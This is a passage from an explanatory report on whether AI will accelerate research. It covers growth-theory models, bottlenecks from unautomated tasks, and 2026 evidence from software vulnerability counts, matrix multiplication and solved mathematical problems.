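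### Whether estimates from people apply to AI

Even perfect measurements of the past would describe human researchers, and AI researchers differ in ways that could change both exponents.

AI researchers could duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, which would lower λ. People with different educations tend to try different approaches, while a thousand copies of one model may all begin with the same idea. A company could reduce the problem by giving the copies different instructions or having them share results, but historical data can't show how well this would work.

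Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication in research to the fall in researchers' average ability as research expands. Identical copies of a model would all be equally able, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect λ to be higher for AI, closer to 1.

β might also be lower for AI, because copies of a trained model would avoid the burden of knowledge. That burden may explain a factor of about 2.4 out of the 41-fold decline in research productivity, and without that factor β would be about a quarter lower. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, lowering β from 2.4 to 1.8 increases the result from 33-fold to about 90-fold.

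Each new generation of AI has to be trained, which has taken months for the largest models. Forethought suggests that companies would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency improved 30-fold, for instance, they could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a similar argument about the supply of training data.

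Counting AI researchers as if they were people is also questionable. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers who would contribute the same amount. That works for copies of a human-level system, but companies would also make their systems smarter. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in some fields the best people are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. If intelligence matters that much, their calculation is too cautious. Ho and Whitfill give the opposite example of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. Infinitely many copies of it would arguably change very little. Economists have almost no data on how much an increase in intelligence adds to research effort.

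The biggest problem is that the forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. American research effort rose 23-fold over roughly 80 years, or about 4% a year. In the conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold in ten years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the formula doesn't limit how much research can happen at the same time. With enough researchers, it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time to run.

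The formula is better supported for a tenfold increase in effort, because the American record includes an increase of that size, though a much slower one. For that increase, it gives 33 years of progress in a decade, which is already a large acceleration. Results in the hundreds of years assume that the curve keeps its shape over a further millionfold increase in effort.

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data would add little, and suggest experiments instead. A company could randomly give its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. This would directly measure how much progress depends on computing power, which no historical series does. The results might not apply to the largest models, and testing whether they do would take as much computing power as training one.

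## How unautomated tasks limit the speed-up

Research consists of different tasks that depend on one another. A chemist who can design a million molecules a day still has to make and test them, and if testing stays slow, faster design soon stops helping. The idea production function omits this limit. It represents research effort as a single quantity, so enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else.

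In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones build a theory of growth on this problem. They start from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, such as many services, take up more of it. Growth then depends increasingly on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen when AI automates research, and that it can prevent explosive growth.

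### Tasks done one after another

Suppose people take 100 days to finish a project, doing its tasks in sequence. If AI does half of the work instantly, the project still takes 50 days, so the gain is twofold. If AI does 90% of the work, ten days remain and the gain is tenfold. At 99%, one day remains and the gain is 100-fold. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

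Here f is the automated share of the original working time, and k is AI's speed on that share relative to people's. If k is 10 instead of infinite, the three gains shrink to 1.8-fold, 5.3-fold and 9.2-fold.

The last few tasks matter most, because going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the speed, as much as automating the first half of the work does. A moderate share of automation therefore speeds up research less than it might seem to. AI completed 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026. If that work used to take 26% of the time and now takes none, a project with the same mix of tasks, done one after another, would go only 1.35 times as fast.

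### How easily one input replaces another

Not all research works like a sequence, and economists describe the other possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far people shift from one input to another when their relative price changes. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities when the relative price changes by 1%.

Suppose a laboratory designs and tests drug molecules, and designs become much cheaper. If good designs can replace most of the tests, the laboratory buys so many designs that they take up more of its budget than before, and the elasticity is above 1. If every design still needs a test, the laboratory buys only a few more designs and spends most of its money on testing, and the elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of zero, extra designs are worthless without extra tests.

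When the elasticity is below 1, even an infinite amount of one input produces a finite result. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for the limit:

largest possible gain = (1 / (1 − f))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In this formula, f is the share of costs that goes to the tasks AI makes infinitely productive, and σ is the elasticity. The table shows the result for three values of f.

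| Elasticity | Half automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 7.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 8-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

An elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law, which describes tasks done in sequence. Unautomated tasks limit the speed-up more at lower elasticities, and as the elasticity rises above 0.5, the limit quickly becomes too high to matter.

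Forecasts can therefore differ greatly depending on this elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result for an elasticity of 0.2, but with an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double.

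Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for the whole economy, based on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values should be upper limits for σ, because they also reflect firms' option to automate more tasks. Spending on computers also fits a low σ. Computing became vastly cheaper after 2000, yet computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

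Research may be a little more flexible. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a typical elasticity of about 0.5. But those estimates measure how well members of a research team can make up for one another, which may be a poor guide to how well AI can make up for a missing experiment.

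### What 70 years of automation show

Aghion and colleagues show how growth could have stayed near 2% a year while machines kept taking over tasks. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation raises the share of income that goes to machines, but the goods they make also get cheaper, which lowers that share. In their example the two effects come to balance, with about a third of income going to machines. Growth is then steady even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks.

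Jones and Tonetti used American data to work out how much of past growth came from automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how many were done by machines. In their March 2026 draft, the automated share of tasks in private business rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

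A firm switches a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people hardly do:

TFP growth = baseline growth + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that improves the whole economy. For private business, Jones and Tonetti estimate it at −0.1% a year. Machines earned 35% of income and improved 3.6 percentage points faster than people, which adds about 1.3 points. Together these roughly match actual TFP growth of 1.2%.

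They then imagined that machines had improved just as fast, but that firms had automated nothing more after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, making those tasks so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. If research works the same way, making AI better at tasks it already does will add much less than extending it to new ones.

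The 87% figure is sensitive to the elasticity and even more so to the automation rate. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises above 100% with 0.5, which means that TFP would have shrunk. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. ChatGPT's estimate is weak support for such a sensitive result because it relies on a language model's guess about how many tasks machines did in 1960.

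### Two projections for AI

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, and machines take over more of the work of producing goods and ideas. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth speeds up only slightly, to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. The income figure was 19% in their January version, and Charles Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk give 15%, apparently also for 2060.

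In the other projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March draft, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In a later version, it reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

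Growth accelerates in both projections, and the bottlenecks mainly delay the largest gains. Even when Jones and Tonetti assume that people will always do 3% of the tasks, growth in the slower projection follows the same path for the next 75 years as with full automation.

The model is less useful for predicting the pace of research. It treats automation as a single process across the whole economy, so it doesn't allow AI to automate software research any sooner than rewiring old buildings or teaching kindergarten. If research is automated first, technological progress could speed up well before GDP growth does. The faster projection isn't an upper limit, since it assumes only that AI spreads as computers did within the computer industry.

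### A research laboratory with one slow step

Benjamin Jones applies the same reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Human work initially accounts for two-thirds of costs, equipment and materials account for the rest, and the elasticity is 0.5. If everything except the human work became infinitely productive, research would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the non-human tasks, and the rest still needed ordinary microscopes, centrifuges or particle accelerators, infinite intelligence would speed up research by 44%.

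The gains are much larger when AI also takes over human tasks. If machines are infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the human tasks makes research four times as fast, and automating 90% makes it 225 times as fast. The second figure is far above the tenfold gain from Amdahl's law because the laboratory can move its money to the remaining tasks. With 90% automated, a tenth of the human work is left, or one-fifteenth of the original total, so research is 15 times as fast. Spending the whole budget on that fifteenth multiplies the speed by 15 again.

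The second factor of 15 requires that 15 times as many people finish a task in a fifteenth of the time. That may be true of checking a large set of results, but not of a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. If extra staff can't speed up the remaining tasks at all, the gain stays at 15-fold.

In this model, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before research can go ten times as fast, no matter how intelligent the AI is. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Benjamin Jones therefore expects much larger gains in mathematics and software design than in experimental fields. He thinks even a superintelligence might speed up progress only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

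A shortage of training data, as well as physical work, could slow automation, because data may run short in fields where nobody has recorded much. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) analyses this possibility. In one version of the model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly. For example, it might halve in ten years, then take another 20 years to halve again, then 40. AI can also relieve a shortage of data. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on other proteins.

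Judgement about which problems matter is harder to measure. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones similarly writes that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Evidence from drug companies also suggests that judgement matters, since Bazzichi and colleagues report that AI helps most at firms with enough expertise to recognise its false positives.

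These examples show that judgement was a bottleneck while machines could only calculate. Whether it remains one depends on whether AI learns to choose problems well. So far, AI seems worse at choosing problems than at solving them. For example, AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

### Computing power for AI experiments

AI research needs computing power, though not wet laboratories or patients. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea for a better training method works. Inference Magazine considers experiments, not researchers, the main constraint on AI companies. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster" with ten times the computing power.

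A fivefold gain from a tenfold increase implies an exponent of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. Ho and Whitfill got nearly the same weight for computing power, two-thirds, from its share of research spending. The first figure is a single researcher's guess, and the second assumes that companies divide their budgets in proportion to what each input contributes.

Even if 0.7 is right, it doesn't show how much AI researchers could achieve without more chips, because that also depends on the elasticity. Suppose the remaining 0.3 is the exponent on labour. If the elasticity is 1, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 1,000^0.3, or about eight times, as fast, and a million times as many make it 63 times as fast. If the elasticity is 0.5, with the same starting weights, no number of researchers can make progress more than 1.43 times as fast, which almost rules out a large speed-up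 from software alone. The Gemini researcher's guess doesn't show which elasticity is right, because it also fits an elasticity of 0.5 if computing power starts with a weight of 0.89 instead of 0.7, which lowers the limit to 1.13 times.

History gives some support to the tighter limit. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that computing power was the binding constraint on early research into neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI. Slow machines kept the networks small, and spending more wouldn't have solved the problem because the hardware was too inefficient. Data was scarce for the same reason, since collecting internet-sized amounts of text required cheap computers and many people using them.

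Early researchers lacked the computing power to run a useful neural network, whereas companies now have enough chips for a great many small experiments. More efficient software lets the same chips run more of them, and Forethought expects AI to get better at choosing which to run. More and better-chosen small experiments would ease the computing constraint only if their results reliably predict what happens in large models. Some of the most valuable past improvements worked mainly at large scale, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments are reliable enough.

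### When automation outruns the bottlenecks

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI will automate more of the slow tasks over time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The general condition is that two feedback loops, one through better technology and one through the extra research funding that growth provides, must together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation where AI automates all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

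Amdahl's law shows why the speed of automation matters. If AI takes over 90% of the work and then stops, research can go at most ten times as fast. But if the share left to people halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the speed of research doubles every year. There is always a bottleneck, but it soon moves to a different task as more work is automated. After ten years, people do about 0.1% of the work and research is about 1,000 times as fast.

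A low elasticity weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. At an elasticity of 0.3, each halving of the remaining work raises the limit on speed by only 35%. Ten halvings raise it about 20-fold, but the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could offset much of that gain.

Jones and Tonetti's own model has a similar condition. Growth eventually explodes if this ratio is above 1:

(human improvement + 1.43 × automation rate) / growth rate of output

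The 1.43 comes from their elasticity of 0.3. They assume that people improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%. With the historical automation rate of 1.7%, the ratio is 0.98, and with the computer industry's rate of about 4%, it is 2.1. By this approximation, an automation rate just above 1.75% a year would be enough to raise the ratio above 1. Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree with Davidson and colleagues about how fast automation is likely to be and how soon the effect would appear, not about whether fast automation can overcome bottlenecks.

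*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes weak links. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity would then stop mattering because human labour would no longer be the weak link. But it could still matter, because a shortage of energy or the time a trial takes can also limit output. The date for robots is also speculative, because it extends METR's trend from software tasks to physical ones.

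Automation at Anthropic has recently been far faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's data. The share of the company's research and development work in which people did more than supervise at a high level fell from 99% to 74% in five months. At that pace it would halve every year, while the remaining human tasks in the American economy took about 40 years to halve. Five months is a short record, though, and companies probably automate the easiest tasks first.

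A longer record of the share left to people would be the best evidence on which side is right. If that share keeps halving about once a year after it falls below 20% or 10%, Davidson and colleagues' condition becomes much more plausible. If each halving takes longer than the last, the remaining tasks are probably different in kind, as in Farboodi and colleagues' model.

Measuring how quickly companies complete research would help researchers estimate the elasticity. If AI did 90% of a company's research work almost instantly and the company improved its models only twice as fast as before, that would imply an elasticity of about 0.23. Improving them ten times as fast would imply 0.5. Researchers would have to allow for ideas getting harder to find over the same period.

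If AI labour gets cheaper and companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on chips, laboratories and the remaining human experts, that would also suggest those inputs are hard to replace. For computing power, a company could also run the experiment Ho and Whitfill propose, which sets computing budgets at random. A version that varied the number of AI researchers while holding the chips fixed would come closest to testing a software-only speed-up.

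## The rate of discovery in mathematics, algorithms and software security

AI made enough discoveries in 2026 to test forecasts based on past rates, at least in fields that keep good records. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* is the broadest comparison and covers the year up to mid-August. Some of the largest discoveries came later and changed the comparison for mathematics and for one of the algorithms.

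### Up to August 2026

METR plotted every public series of discoveries it could find. It chose January 2026 as the dividing line because AI's effects might begin to show then, rather than estimating the date from the data. It counted all discoveries, including those people made without AI. AI could therefore make many discoveries without raising the total if people would have made the same ones anyway.

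Discovery accelerated most in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break into a program. The table shows how many flaws were on record for four widely used products. The fourth column assumes the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | 2026 pace compared with 2025 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
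| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Firefox's and Microsoft's records credit AI with finding only a small share of the flaws, although Microsoft told its customers in July to expect higher numbers because AI was helping defenders find more. People are also spending much more on the search. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. More spending raises the count even if people find no more flaws per dollar than before. METR's series don't include spending, so they can't be used to separate the effect of more spending from that of finding more flaws per dollar.

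The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck recorded 45% more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months but only 10% more exploited ones. That gap may narrow, since attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw.

METR found weak evidence of some acceleration in mathematics. It looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them. One of the best is Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, people and AI systems solved two more and half of another. Even if the half is counted as a whole, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in a period that long about one time in nine.

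Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left a much longer list of problems, and the rate at which these were solved clearly increased. But METR had to guess when each problem was solved from the publication years of cited papers, a method the list's keeper warns against. The reconstructed series also rises in 2024, for which METR has no good explanation.

None of METR's seven series on algorithms showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model with a single change, which made the program 0.6% faster. The record in a long-running contest to compress a copy of Wikipedia had stood since October 2023. An AI system did set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

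This puzzled METR, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method improved on the best known result for all five optimisation problems they tried. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. METR warned that AI agents had collected and analysed the data, and that its checks had probably missed some mistakes.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

One of METR's seven series records the best known method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for two tables with n rows and n columns, so doubling n means eight times as much work. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, so doubling n means only seven times as much work. Mathematicians have been trying to lower the exponent ever since, but it can't go below 2 because the answer has n² entries.

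The exponent of matrix multiplication fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Progress then almost stopped, and between 2010 and 2024 the exponent fell by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall called the gains since 1987 small and "extremely difficult to obtain".

A forecaster in 2024 who asked when the exponent would reach 2.25 could have got two very different answers:

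- at the pace of 2010 to 2024: 0.1213 / 0.00017 per year = about 700 years
- at the pace of 1969 to 1990: 0.1213 / 0.0206 per year = about 6 years

On 2 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof of an exponent of 2.25 for matrix multiplication. This lowered the best known exponent by about 50 times as much as all the improvements between 2010 and 2024 combined. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how several mathematicians then proved the result in other ways and extended it to more kinds of numbers.

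The faster pace came much closer, but nobody had a good reason to choose it in 2024. A forecast made in 1990 using that pace would have been badly wrong, giving 2.25 in 1996 and 2 in 2008.

The slow trend mostly reflected diminishing returns from one technique. Most records since 1990 had come from refining the laser method. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an August 2026 entry on a website of open problems, mathematicians had proved that the laser method's standard form could not get below 2.3725 and that broad generalisations of it could not get below about 2.308. The AI proof started from polynomial multiplication instead. Someone who knew these limits could have predicted that the laser method would stall, but not when anyone would find a replacement.

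On 24 November, OpenAI published a second AI-written proof, which shows that the exponent is exactly 2.25. If a better algorithm existed, someone could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than the minimum size set by another result, so no better algorithm can exist.

Before November, nobody had ruled out an exponent of 2, and many researchers expected it. Any trend line fitted to the earlier records would have continued below 2.25. The record now cannot improve any further, however good AI becomes.

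The jump has had no practical effect so far. For tables with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is about a third of n^2.3713, but the formula leaves out each method's overhead, and Maier doesn't expect practical computing to change. A forecaster who used the exponent to measure useful progress in algorithms would have wrongly concluded that such progress had accelerated sharply.

### Two Millennium problems in three months

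In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003. Nobody solved another until September 2026, when OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

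One solution in 26 years is a rate of 0.038 a year, or 0.0096 in three months. If solutions arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of two or more in a short period is about half the square of the expected number:

0.0096² / 2 = 0.000046, or about 1 in 20,000

That figure makes a constant rate look somewhat less plausible than it is, because it applies to three months chosen in advance. The chance that two solutions would fall within three months of each other at some point in 26 years is about 1 in 100. A single earlier solution is also too little to estimate a rate from, and if the true rate were three times as high, the chance of two solutions in a given three months would be about 1 in 2,400. Even so, a constant rate is a poor explanation of what happened.

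The two solutions weren't independent either. OpenAI ran its model on the Millennium problems, spending millions of dollars on computing power, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Competition between the companies therefore helped to bring the results close together in time.

A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters who had allowed for AI still expected a proof in 2035, according to thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Their forecast was nine years too late, but much closer than the constant historical rate, which implies a wait of about 156 years for any particular problem when spread over the six that were open at the start of 2026.

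AI did only part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude toward a simpler version of the problem he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026)). Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working on a different proof without AI. His draft runs to more than 900 pages and still has gaps, but it suggests that people might soon have solved the problem anyway.

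The new rate is no better as a forecast than the old one. At two solutions every three months, the remaining four problems would all be solved by the middle of 2027.

### Counting solved problems

A longer list of problems gives a steadier measure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months up to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. The yearly pace was therefore more than 60 times the average for 1992 to 2025.

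The ranking measures fame, which affects the result in two ways. AI companies want to solve famous problems, so the rate may have risen more for these than for less famous ones. Authors also keep mentioning a problem for as long as it stays open, so the list may favour problems that survived until recently, which would make the earlier decades look slower than they were.

Some mathematicians suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. djbinder found no support for this suspicion. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

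The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model completely solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples, close to djbinder's figure. The average result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

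The model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, and completely solved about 6%. Most of the problems got a single prompt (thezvi (2026), *New Math from OpenAI*). If OpenAI had posed 40,000 similar problems to the same model, it would have had about 3,700 results to announce without the model being any better at mathematics.

The success rate is more informative than the total, but it is hard to compare over time. In August, a writer at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried for an earlier release. The October rate looks higher, but the problems were different, and OpenAI has not published the ones its model failed to solve (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026)).

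Famous problems don't seem to have been harder for the model. Leech and colleagues count 90 results from a list of the 500 most important open problems. Even if OpenAI posed all 500 to the model, the success rate was 18%, twice the overall rate. The comparison is rough, because one proof can settle several related entries. The ranking also comes from language models that compared the problems in pairs, and ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) warns that it doesn't represent an expert consensus.

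Left to Solve is at the other extreme. An 18-year-old student launched the website on 26 November so that people could lend their AI subscriptions to solving math problems. By the following Monday it reported 2,616 solved problems, seven times as many as OpenAI's release. But many came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some agents had correctly proved statements that didn't match the original questions (Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*).

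### The mathematicians' objections

After OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. They object to AI companies testing new models on open problems, which they say could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

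Their objection also matters for forecasting. Solved problems were a good measure of progress partly because people could rarely solve a hard one without inventing something new. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, calls solved problems a proxy for new understanding and accuses OpenAI of exploiting the difference between the two.

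Mathematicians had the Riemann proof before they understood it. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of computer code and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Others soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000, and leading mathematicians have begun to understand the argument (Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*).

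The AI proofs contain new ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes two of OpenAI's solutions as deeply creative. Both apply a trick of his to problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results but has no doubt that people would find uses for some of the ideas if they understood them. If so, the benefits depend on how fast people can understand the ideas, or on whether AI does that too.

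Mathematicians also worry that they will run out of good problems. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wrote that AI had touched every major open problem he had ever publicly mentioned. OpenAI's releases probably solved eight of the ten problems that the group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio had most hoped to see settled (GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026)).

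In the past, mathematicians found new conjectures while struggling with old ones. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers no longer end their papers with open questions because they don't want AI systems to collect them. If fewer good problems appear, the number of solutions will eventually fall even while AI gets better at mathematics, and this could look like a slowdown in AI.

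The number theorist Frank Calegari thinks these fears are exaggerated. He argues that a field's central problems mark the limits of current knowledge, and that solving them doesn't end the field, just as the periodic table didn't end chemistry. But he also points out that interest in finite groups dropped after mathematicians classified the simple ones, although rich questions remained (news.at's *Mathematik und KI*). The supply of problems therefore depends partly on whether people still want to work on them.

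### Telling a jump from a lasting rise

The burst of results in 2026 could be a one-time harvest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

share left on the tree = h × e^(−human work − AI work) + (1 − h) × e^(−human work)

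Work here means effort multiplied by picking speed. AI work appears only in the first part, so no amount of it can pick the apples above the robot's reach. The robot progresses quickly at first, then hardly at all until a taller robot arrives. Meanwhile, people keep picking at their old rate.

Most forecasts of a large speed-up assume an idea production function in which AI adds to research effort, so doubling the number of AI researchers always helps. In the apple-picking model, running the same agent twice adds little, because the second run mostly finds what the first one found.

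When Cunningham and Shetty wrote in April, the evidence from AI research fitted their model. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had invented a training method that cut the time by 21%, while two typical AI contributions cut it by about 1% each. They estimated that an agent could make progress on such a problem equivalent to a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck. Tao similarly said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the easiest Erdős problems, and that about six hundred remained unsolved.

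An invented example shows why it is hard to tell a jump from a lasting rise. It uses a list of 100 open problems and ignores the few that people solve alone. With a fixed reach, one model is capable of solving 40 of the problems, and every six months it solves 80% of those 40 that remain. With a growing reach, a new model arrives every six months and is capable of solving 20 more. With full reach, AI is capable of solving any problem on the list and solves 32% of the remaining problems every six months.

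| Six-month period | Solved with fixed reach | Solved with growing reach | Solved with full reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

All three start with 32 solutions, the number djbinder counted, so the record up to December 2026 fits any of them. Another six months of data would be enough to recognise a fixed reach, but growing reach and full reach would still look the same after a year. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth in practice, because companies release new models so often.

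Some of the 2026 results do look like a backlog. After OpenAI's August release, Fournier-Facio named two more problems in group theory that people might try with AI. Within days, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already on sale, so AI had been able to solve the problem for some time before anyone asked it to.

AI can also solve harder problems than before. OpenAI tried the Millennium problems for its August release and failed, then solved one, Navier–Stokes, in September. However, it used far more computing power on Navier–Stokes than on a typical problem, which may explain part of the change. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence against the idea that AI solves only the easiest open problems, since people had named it in advance as an especially hard test.

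OpenAI could test whether more computing power would let the same model solve more problems by giving it a second, equally long attempt at the roughly 3,600 on which it made no progress. If it solved only a handful, the October release was mostly a one-time jump for that model. If it solved another 9%, more computing power would keep producing results. Giving the same problems to the next model would then show how many more it can solve.

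In Cunningham and Shetty's model, acceleration in AI research sustains itself only if each doubling of an agent's time horizon produces more than one further doubling in the next generation. The rate of discovery in mathematics can't be used to test this condition, because solving a conjecture rarely makes the next model better.

Outsiders need lists of problems fixed in advance so that they can see AI's failures as well as its successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one such list, in which mathematicians graded open problems by significance. As of August, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

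Software security allows a similar test. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, so a model that has searched it thoroughly should find fewer the next time. If the count for cURL falls back while people spend as much on the search as before, the rise in 2026 came largely from a backlog of old flaws. If new models keep finding serious flaws in code that earlier models have already searched, models are still getting better at finding them.

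## New technology in medicine, materials and the wider economy

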